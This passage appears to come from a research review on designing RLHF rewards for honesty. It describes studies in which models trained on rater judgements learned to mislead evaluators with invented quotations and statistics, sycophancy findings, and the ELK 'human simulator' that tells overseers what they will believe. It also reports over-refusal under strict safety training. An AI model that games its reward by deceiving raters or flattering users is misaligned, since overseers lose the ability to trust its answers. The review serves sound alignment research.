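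Bai and colleagues used the same weighted loss with harmlessness in place of honesty, and found that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict badly. Preference models they trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and those trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found the same pattern in smaller models trained on the same Anthropic data. Guessing would have been right half the time, but the helpfulness models preferred refusing a dangerous request to complying with it only 0.2% of the time. The harmlessness models preferred a proper answer to a harmless but alarming-sounding question only 6% of the time.

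Bai and colleagues largely solved the problem, especially in large models, by mixing the data. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model but by only 1.5% in their largest. They suggest that the preference model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard. Classifying requests would be fairly easy with their data, because raters tried to provoke harmful answers in one task and asked for ordinary help in the other.

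Honesty would probably conflict with helpfulness much less often than harmlessness does. A refusal is often the best answer to a harmful request and the worst answer to an ordinary one, whereas a true answer is usually also more useful. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, so a preference model trained only on helpfulness should predict correctness far better than chance. Bai and colleagues describe the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as "relatively unique". When they added comparisons of summaries to the training mixture, their large models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

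But a preference model trained on helpfulness could do worse than chance on honesty for pairs like the election pair. Pooling the data may not help much with these pairs, because the same election question appears in both datasets with nothing in it to show whether to judge the responses on helpfulness or honesty.

### One output for each rating

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a single preference model with five outputs, one for each quality that raters had scored. They started from Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, and added a layer that turns its internal representation of the finished answer into five numbers. Training minimised the mean squared error:

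L = average over the five qualities of (predicted score − raters' score)²

If raters give the fluent answer 3.5 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, the two outputs can learn those scores without any contradiction.

Training with squared error also gives the scores a fixed meaning. A prediction of 3 for correctness means that raters would typically give the answer 3 out of 4, whatever the question. Wang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model learns only the gap between answers to the same request. Adding five points to the score of every answer about elections would leave its loss unchanged, so an answer that scores 2 on one question may be better than one that scores 4 on another. A developer needs a fixed scale to set a minimum honesty score.

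A preference model can also learn from comparisons for helpfulness and scores for honesty. If h is the helpfulness output and t the honesty output, the loss for a pair is:

L = −log σ(h_chosen − h_rejected) + λ × average over both answers of (t_predicted − t_rated)²

If a rater marks an answer "cannot judge", the developer leaves that answer out of the honesty term. The developer can therefore collect helpfulness judgements for every pair and pay for careful honesty ratings on only some answers.

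A preference model with separate outputs for helpfulness and correctness can still predict almost the same score for both. When it is trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction for answers it can't distinguish is their average rating. Suppose ten polished answers all get 3 for helpfulness, and nine also get 3 for correctness, but one gets 0 because an expert noticed a false number. If the model can't distinguish the false answer from the others, its best prediction for correctness is 2.7 for all ten, so the expert's rating hardly affects the reward for the false answer.

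*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a version of this design that has 19 outputs and takes less computation to train. The researchers kept an existing preference model with 8 billion parameters unchanged and fitted only a new final layer, using ordinary linear regression, which runs on a standard processor once the model's internal features have been saved. But each output can only reweight features that the network already had, so if those features don't distinguish true claims from convincing ones, the honesty output can't either.

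Slight evidence suggests that ArmoRM handles different qualities differently. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through the network a preference between two answers takes shape. In a model with a single output, the preference formed about 90% of the way through for every quality tested. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier, and earliest on average for correctness. However, the results varied widely between pairs of answers, and a preference that forms early isn't necessarily accurate.

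ArmoRM's honesty output also has the weakness of its labels, which GPT-4 wrote for UltraFeedback. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) nonetheless used it in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* to rank more than 4,000 language models by honesty, based on their answers to an instruction-following test. The ranking shows which models give answers that GPT-4 would probably call honest.

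### Separate models

A developer can also train one preference model for helpfulness and another for honesty. This costs more, but the developer can then retrain the honesty model when better labels become available and give it source passages that the helpfulness model doesn't need.

Tanwar and Atanasova offer some evidence that two goals can interfere with each other when they share a network. About half of the neurons they identified as most important in the helpfulness models were also among the most important in the harmlessness models. They copied the activity of these shared neurons from each single-purpose model into a model trained on both goals. On harmlessness tests, copying from the helpfulness model and copying from the harmlessness model tended to move the combined model's accuracy in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tests the two effects showed almost no relationship.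 They did not study honesty, which may have more in common with helpfulness than harmlessness does.

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) train separate language models and combine the models themselves. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no preference model. For each pair of answers, DPO makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model.

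The researchers train one model on the original labels and another on reversed labels, then subtract the second model's parameters from the first's. The result is a "preference vector" φ, which they can add to the starting model θ in any strength η:

θ_combined = θ_start + η₁ × φ_helpful + η₂ × φ_harmless + η₃ × φ_honest

The developer can change the strengths without further training. In a test with a small Llama model, adding the honesty vector to the other two raised the honesty score from −1.17 to 0.35. Helpfulness also rose, from 1.39 to 2.27, while harmlessness fell slightly, from 3.59 to 3.37.

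This result suggests that honesty needn't reduce helpfulness, but the honesty data again came from UltraFeedback. Liang and colleagues also measured honesty with a preference model they had trained to score it, so the gain in honesty doesn't establish that the answers contained fewer false claims. Helpfulness may even have risen because the honesty labels partly measured general quality.

### Rules for combining the scores

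The rule for combining the two scores can determine which answer ranks highest. The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 4. One of the scored answers is the short true one, which says little more than that a candidate needs 270 electoral votes.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Short true answer | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Fluent answer, if raters catch the false numbers | 3.5 | 1.0 |
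| Fluent answer, if raters miss them | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The next table shows the reward for each answer under different rules.

| Rule | Abstention | Short true answer | Fluent, errors caught | Fluent, errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness + honesty | 4.3 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × honesty | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Helpfulness, if honesty is at least 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Rejected | 3.5 |
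| Honesty rounded to a whole number, then helpfulness | 4, then 0.5 | 4, then 2.5 | 1, then 3.5 | 4, then 3.5 |
| Weights for this request: 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.7 for honesty | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

A weighted sum lets helpfulness make up for falsehood. With weights of 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.8 for honesty, an extra 1.2 points of helpfulness offset the loss of one point of honesty. In the original pair, equal weights narrowly favour the fluent answer even when raters catch its errors, but the abstention scores higher once honesty has about 1.07 times the weight of helpfulness. A small change in the weights can therefore decide whether a serious falsehood gets rewarded. However, a sum does penalise minor errors less than major ones.

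With a **minimum honesty score**, an answer below the minimum fails however helpful it is. Honesty above the minimum earns no extra reward, so the short true answer easily outscores the abstention. But if the minimum is 3.0, an answer rated 2.9 fails while one rated 3.0 keeps its full helpfulness score, even though the 0.1 difference may be only noise in the ratings.

Safe-RLHF, an existing method for harmlessness, makes this sudden drop more gradual. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the method trains a model to maximise helpfulness while limiting harm, using a separate model to score each. It enforces the limit through a penalty that grows while the model exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays within it. A developer could apply the same method to honesty.

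However, strict limits can make a model too cautious. Liang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Safe-RLHF refused 21% of TruthfulQA's harmless factual questions, while their own combined model refused 10%. They suspect that the Safe-RLHF training rewarded caution too much.

The developer can rank answers by honesty first and use helpfulness only to break ties. Applied literally, this rule means helpfulness almost never affects the ranking, because preference models output decimals and exact ties are rare. An abstention that scores 3.8 for honesty would beat a short true answer that scores 3.7, although that difference is meaningless.

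Treating close honesty scores as ties, and letting helpfulness break them, can make preferences circular. Suppose answers A, B and C score 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 for honesty and 1, 2 and 3 for helpfulness, and any honesty gap under 0.5 counts as a tie. B beats A and C beats B because they are more helpful, but A beats C because it is more honest. No single reward can reproduce this cycle. Rounding the honesty scores before comparing them avoids it, but two nearly equal scores can then round to different values, so the slightly more honest answer wins however unhelpful it is.

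Liang and colleagues tested a simpler priority rule for harmlessness, which chose the more helpful answer if both were safe and the more harmless one otherwise. The same Llama model trained with this rule refused only 7% of the harmless questions, but it scored much lower for harmlessness than the one trained with Safe-RLHF. A version of the rule for honesty would choose the short true answer over the abstention, and the abstention over the fluent answer when raters catch the false numbers.

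**Weights that depend on the request.** ArmoRM includes a small network, called a gate, that reads the request and sets the weight of each output:

reward = g₁(request) × score₁ + g₂(request) × score₂ + … + g₁₉(request) × score₁₉

The gate could give honesty a large weight for a question about elections and a small one for a request for a poem, which is sensible because a poem may contain few factual claims. But for any single request, the combined score is still a weighted sum, so a high helpfulness rating can make up for a low honesty rating caused by a false claim.

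If the gate learns its weights from raters' overall choices, and raters keep choosing fluent false answers about elections, it will learn to give honesty little weight on those questions. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for honesty, the fluent answer scores 3.0 and the short true one 2.7, even when the honesty rating reflects the fluent answer's errors. The developer would have collected separate honesty ratings but used raters' overall choices to set how much those ratings count. Setting the weights by hand, or learning them from expert-checked pairs, would avoid this.

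When raters miss the false numbers, the fluent answer gets the highest reward under every rule in the table. Ranking strictly by unrounded honesty scores would reward the abstention most and put the fluent answer last, though only by 0.1 or 0.2. A developer should therefore improve the honesty rating before putting much effort into choosing a rule.

### When the weights hardly matter

Even with good ratings, a weighted sum changes little if honesty and helpfulness nearly always rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues used this reward to train their language models:

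reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Correctness has the largest weight, so the reward seems to put truth first. To see how much that weight does, leave out coherence and call the remaining weights a and b. Raters' helpfulness and correctness scores had almost exactly the same spread, with standard deviations of 1.270 and 1.269. For two scores with equal spreads and a correlation of ρ, the sum's correlation with helpfulness is:

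(a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ)

With weights of a = 0.65 on helpfulness and b = 0.8 on the other rating, and a correlation of ρ = 0.943 between the two ratings, the correlation between the weighted sum and helpfulness is 1.404/1.429, or about 0.98. Using the sum as the reward would therefore rank most answers in almost exactly the same order as using helpfulness alone.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on correctness | Correlation of the sum with helpfulness |
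|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.65 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 |

Even if the developer ignored helpfulness, the reward would still have a correlation of 0.94 with it. We can also infer little from the weights about what Wang and colleagues valued, because they chose the ones that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a test of preference models whose main categories are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. When two scores are this similar, quite different weights can separate the answers almost equally well.

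The weights still matter for the few pairs where the two ratings conflict. In the election example, the fluent answer scores three points higher than the abstention on helpfulness alone, but 0.3 lower on the weighted sum.

The developer can give these cases more influence by adding pairs in which a useful answer is false and a less useful one is true. If that lowered the correlation between the two ratings in the training data to 0.5, the sum with the same weights would correlate with helpfulness at 0.83. The training data would also contain more examples of what makes the two ratings differ. This works only if someone has checked the facts, because otherwise the added pairs would teach the model the raters' mistakes.

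### Results from Nvidia's models

Wang and colleagues tested several ways of training a language model on the HelpSteer2 data. They measured correctness with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and helpfulness with MT Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers out of 10.

| Stage or method | How the method judged answers | TruthfulQA | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 0.6025 | 7.96 |
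| DPO | Raters' helpfulness scores | 0.6321 | 8.04 |
| DPO followed by iterative DPO | The combined reward in the later stage | 0.6328 | 8.09 |
| PPO | The combined reward | 0.5629 | 8.13 |

For DPO, the researchers treated the answer with the higher helpfulness score as preferred and dropped pairs with equal scores. For iterative DPO, they had the resulting model write ten answers to each of 20,000 new requests. Their preference model scored the answers, and they ran DPO again with the highest-scoring answer to each request as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

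The DPO stage that used only helpfulness produced 0.0296 of the 0.0303 total gain on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness, since the more helpful answer was usually also the more correct one. The later stage, which used the combined reward, added only 0.0007. Correctness scores may have had little left to add, or a second round of DPO may have helped less than the first regardless of the reward.

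Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic learning algorithm for RLHF. It limits the size of each change to the language model and subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model drifts from its starting point.

After PPO training, the model's TruthfulQA score fell by about four percentage points, even though the reward included correctness, while its helpfulness on MT Bench rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model got worse at multiple-choice questions because the training requests contained few of them, but they did not test this. If they are right, the model's written answers may not have become less true.

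The combined reward alone also can't explain the fall, since iterative DPO used the same reward without any fall. The two methods had different starting models and different requests. To measure the correctness weight's effect, the researchers would have to run the same method on the same requests, once with the combined reward and once with helpfulness alone.

### Can preference models recognise facts?

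The quality of the final language model depends on how well the preference model recognises false claims in new answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests this directly. In each of the 475 cases in its factuality section, a preference model must score one good answer above three worse ones. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The leading preference models scored much lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, and did particularly badly on factuality, maths and precise instructions.

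Tanwar and Atanasova used the same test to compare their models, and harmlessness training came out ahead of helpfulness training.

| Training data | Average factuality score | Score of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 27.7% | 35.7% |
| Both | 27.2% | 37.5% |

They suggest that harmlessness training makes preference models less likely to favour answers that are only superficially helpful. If so, training on helpfulness could make a preference model worse at recognising truth, which would support rating honesty and helpfulness separately.

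The averages are weak evidence for this. Most of the scores are close to chance, and the order reverses in the largest model, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. Larger models might also show the reversed order.

The harmlessness models also seem to have learned to give lower scores to full, cooperative answers, which may explain why they did better. On an easy test that compared answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one, they scored the better answer higher only 18% of the time. This tendency helps on tests that make the wrong answer look attractive, but it doesn't require any knowledge of the facts.

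### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared merged and separate honesty labels directly. Such an experiment would collect both kinds of label for the same answers, train otherwise identical models on each kind, and check which model makes fewer false claims. Bai and colleagues merged honesty with helpfulness but did not separate them. Wang and colleagues had raters score correctness separately, but had no group answer a merged question. Liang and colleagues added honesty labels to a model that had none, which tests whether the labels have an effect but not whether separate labels work better than merged ones.

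To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would randomly assign raters either to choose the "more helpful and honest" answer or to judge helpfulness and honesty separately. Both groups would need the same total time, because answering two questions might improve the ratings simply by making people read more carefully. The researchers would then train a copy of the same language model on each set of labels, have experts check both models' answers to new questions, and count how often each model declines to answer.

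A third group could judge honesty separately with source passages on the screen. If only that group's labels led to fewer false claims, the benefit would come from giving raters evidence, and the extra question alone would not be worth adding.

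## What a model learns when it is rewarded for the honesty rating

If raters believe some false answers, training a model on their ratings can make it give such answers more often. This can happen whether raters choose the better answer or the more honest one.

In the most relevant experiment, researchers trained a model on people's judgements of correctness, and raters then believed more of its false answers than before. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the experiment's design that limit what developers can conclude from it.

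### Correctness, verdict and prediction

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that an answer could earn:

- the oracle reward, which depends on whether the answer is correct
- the human reward, which is the verdict of a rater with limited time
- the training reward, which is a cheap automatic stand-in for that verdict, usually a preference model's prediction

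The language model learns only from the training reward. The fluent election answer should get an oracle reward of zero, but a hurried rater might call it honest, and a preference model might score it even higher because it names a government website.

Even if raters judge every answer correctly, a preference model trained on their ratings may predict other ratings wrongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid user claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement earns reward whether or not the claim is valid. Similarly, if most confident answers in the honesty data are true, a preference model that can't check facts may learn to reward confidence, even in false answers.

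Training widens these gaps because it searches for high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

new probability of answer y = old probability × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

r(y) is the training reward, β sets how strongly training favors higher reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are polished but false, the rest are true, and the false answers score one point higher for honesty than the true ones.

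| Training pressure β | Share of answers that are false | Gain in average honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.59 |

A developer who looked only at the honesty score would see steady improvement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, that behaviour goes with a higher value of exp(β × r). The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's original share, so training does little to increase convincing falsehoods in a model that almost never writes them. They apply the theorem to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but it holds for any behaviour. Real training algorithms only approximate the idealised training that the theorem assumes.

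### Training on judgements of correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs with real raters. In their reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

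The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, an algorithm Nvidia also tried on HelpSteer2. They ran three versions of the experiment, each with a different reward.

For one version of the reading task, the preference model learned from people's judgements of whether an answer and its supporting argument were correct. These people came from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments and had no time limit. This version is the closest to an honesty rating because nobody asked them which answer they liked.

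For the other version of the reading task, the preference model learned general preferences from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a preference model, so they based the reward on how raters checked programs. In a pilot, raters had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts of two raters.

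New raters then judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per version, without knowing which version had written them. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, had ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

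| Training reward | Raters' approval | Rater error rate | Rater false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness judgements (reading) | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| General preferences (reading) | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Easy tests (programming) | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any version. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

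Training on correctness judgements raised the false positive rate by 24.1 points, compared with 23.5 for training on general preferences. The comparison is rough because the two datasets differed in size and format, but it provides no evidence that asking about correctness protected the raters from these errors.

The error rate in the first row is even more worrying for an honesty rating. Random guessing between two options is wrong half the time, so these raters did better than chance on the old model's answers and worse than chance on the new model's. A developer who audits raters before training can't assume they will be as accurate afterwards.

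The raters' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model often undermined its own false answers, for instance by starting out defending one option and ending up defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently, invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and made subtler errors of logic. One rater who saw invented figures wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

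The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the new model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The old model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

Raters tried at least as hard with the new model. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the new model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Error rates rose for most raters rather than just a few gullible ones (71% of raters in the first version, 76% in the second and 90% in the third).

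As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models by rewarding correctness directly. Those models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. The reading model's arguments were often unconvincing because the reward did not encourage persuasion, and raters tended to say they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the harm, since the same kind of training did far less harm when the reward tracked the truth.

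### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and became suspicious when they reran it (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found the cause in the code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the language model. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The preference models never received the passage and scored only a question, two options and an argument.

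The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the preference model couldn't have recognised it, so the model could learn little except persuasion. Chandna and colleagues regard these as major bugs that make the set-up unrealistic, and note that Wen and colleagues mention neither in their paper.

They then fixed the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages made most of the difference.

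*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original authors' reply. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They say they withheld the passage from the preference model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article.

The critique is convincing about the reading task, because a model that can't see the evidence isn't a fair test of whether RLHF makes capable models misleading. But it doesn't refute all the results. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, had also become more convincing. They also didn't repair the version with correctness judgements. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions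 and limited the length of programs. This may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

Withholding the passage from a model that rates honesty is less artificial than it looks, because a preference model usually scores an answer about the world from the request and the answer alone. If it learned from its training text that there are 538 electors, it can recognise a wrong number, but on an obscure claim it lacks the information it needs, like Wen and colleagues' preference model without the passage. The two experiments together suggest that a developer should give the sources to the honesty model as well as to raters.

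The other limits of the original experiment still apply. The models were small even for 2024, and raters had only three minutes for a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. With more time, they might have caught more of the false answers. Wen and colleagues also asked raters to judge each answer only as a whole, so their results don't cover raters who check one claim at a time.

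### When guessing pays better than abstaining

A higher false positive rate also changes whether a model should admit that it doesn't know. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and raters approve 90% of right answers and rate an abstention honest 60% of the time. These three numbers are invented, but the false positive rates below come from Wen and colleagues' correctness version, rounded to 0.41 and 0.65.

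| Source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right guesses that raters approve | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Wrong guesses that raters approve | 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.29 | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.46 |
| Total for guessing | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Total for abstaining | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Abstaining earns slightly more than guessing at the lower false positive rate, but guessing earns clearly more at the higher one, even though the model's guesses are no more accurate. Guessing becomes the better choice once the rate passes 0.47.

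The same sum gives the confidence a model needs before guessing pays. If a is the approval rate for right answers, f the false positive rate and h the rate at which raters call an abstention honest, guessing pays when the chance of being right exceeds:

(h − f) / (a − f)

When f is 0.41, the threshold is 0.19/0.49, or about 39%. When f is 0.65, there is no threshold, because even a wrong answer earns 0.65, which is more than the 0.60 for abstaining.

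The developer could raise the reward for abstaining, but no single reward would suit every subject. With a reward of 0.75, a model facing the higher false positive rate would guess only when it had at least a 40% chance of being right. On subjects where raters are harder to fool and f is 0.41, the threshold would rise to 69%, and the model would withhold many answers that were probably right.

The real experiment had no abstentions, so the flip is only an illustration. Also, the rate that matters during training is how often the preference model approves false answers. How often raters approve them matters again when the developer collects new ratings on the trained model's answers.

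### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

A model that knows the answer but gives the one the rater will believe would be more troubling than the guessing model, which doesn't know the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem with a thought experiment.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so the video still looks good. To predict that video, the system must in some sense represent the tampering.

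The developers therefore train a "reporter", an added part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The **direct translator** takes what the system represents about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the same video and gives that as its answer.

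A model that reports what is true and a model that reports what people would believe after watching a video give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data can't distinguish them. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the developers most need the truth.

Errors in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 50 wrong. The direct translator is penalised for disagreeing with those 50 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Training would then favour the simulator, because it rewards matching people's judgements.

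A model that represents the number of electors as 538 and is rewarded for the honesty rating could learn to write 538, or to write whichever number raters tend to accept. Both policies earn full marks when raters know the number, but the second earns more when they don't.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they don't claim that the simulator is the usual result. They find it plausible that a model would learn to translate directly, since it already has the information, but they worry that nothing in the training guarantees it.

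The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one attempted solution, which is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the system's internal state. This would penalise a simulator that ignored most of that state. But a simulator could use the state like a random number to pick a scenario that a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without becoming more truthful.

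Wen and colleagues' reading experiment is weak evidence for human simulation. The model didn't have the relevant part of the passage, so it was making up a plausible answer rather than withholding a correct one. Better evidence comes from cases where researchers first establish that the model has the right answer.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma and colleagues created such a case with 15 famous poems. After confirming that each of five AI assistants could name the right poet, they asked the assistants to analyze each poem but credited it to someone else. The assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it. They also backed down when the user questioned their answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

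These assistants date from 2023. Their behaviour alone doesn't show that ratings caused it, so Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Using 266 common misconceptions, they compared the model's scores for answers that corrected the user and answers that convincingly agreed. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

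Crowdworkers without internet access judged the same kinds of pairs and usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the users who held the mistaken belief, so they had nothing to gain from flattery. They were judging whether an argument was convincing, as someone giving an honesty rating would. The researchers had deliberately made the test hard, though, by telling the model to agree convincingly and picking each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

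Two kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning: repeating users' mistakes and giving warmer feedback on work that users said they liked. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. They also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

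In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after their initial training on text, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after preference training, and in their final form. Their three tests covered giving up correct answers, echoing users' opinions, and validating users socially.

After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. On the test closest to honesty, in which a user pushes the model to abandon a correct answer, preference training raised one model's sycophancy rate from 60.5% to 63.8% and lowered the other two models' rates by more than five points each.

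This is good evidence that preference data didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It's weaker evidence about using an honesty rating in RLHF, because the three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, which has no preference model for the language model to exploit. Some of the example answers may also have come from older models that had already gone through preference training.

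The criterion used in the reward has some effect on the model's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge and varied the judge's instructions. Instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down. The researchers picked values likely to encourage agreement, so even this modest difference may be larger than usual.

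Live products can show stronger effects. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became too flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but distinguish it from training on paid raters' judgements. Raters are at least instructed to look for false claims, whereas users who enjoy a flattering answer have little reason to mark it down.

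### How far an imperfect rating helps

Supporters of an honesty rating can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. If raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones, right answers still earn more reward on average, and random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings.

The reply is sound when mistakes are random. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. With nine raters, it is right 95% of the time. Jain and colleagues' raters were about as accurate individually, but their majority verdicts were right only 80.6% of the time. The raters therefore probably shared some mistakes, as they would if the same confident tone misled them all. More ratings won't remove a shared mistake, and a preference model can learn it as easily as a true pattern.

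Even with shared mistakes, the reward for accuracy doesn't vanish. What matters is whether a model gains more by being right or by being convincing. In the guessing example, the average reward is:

p × a + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the chance that an answer is right. Raising p by one percentage point adds (a − f) points of reward. Making wrong answers convincing enough to raise f by one percentage point adds (1 − p) points.

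| Chance of being right | Gain from one more point of accuracy | Gain from one more point of false approval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The table uses the invented approval rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.41. An imperfect honesty rating mainly rewards accuracy on questions the model can usually answer and persuasion on those it usually can't. What the model learns also depends on how hard each kind of improvement is. A model without the passage can hardly become more accurate, so persuasion is the easier way to earn reward. This fits the results on the reading task, where accuracy rose after Chandna and colleagues restored the passages.

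Their repaired run is the best evidence for the reply, because it raised accuracy by 23 points using only an ordinary preference model trained on public votes. The gains on TruthfulQA that Bai and colleagues and Nvidia reported also support it. Sharma and colleagues found both the benefit and its limit. They had a model write 4,096 agreeing answers to each misconception and used different judges to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model still picked an answer that endorsed the misconception about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth did so about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user.

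The researchers also tested the same preference model with a short opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This made its choices more truthful without any new ratings, though still far less truthful than the perfect judge's. The preference model apparently had some information about truth that was not fully reflected in its scores for ordinary conversations. This supports asking about honesty separately, at least where the judge already has the relevant knowledge.

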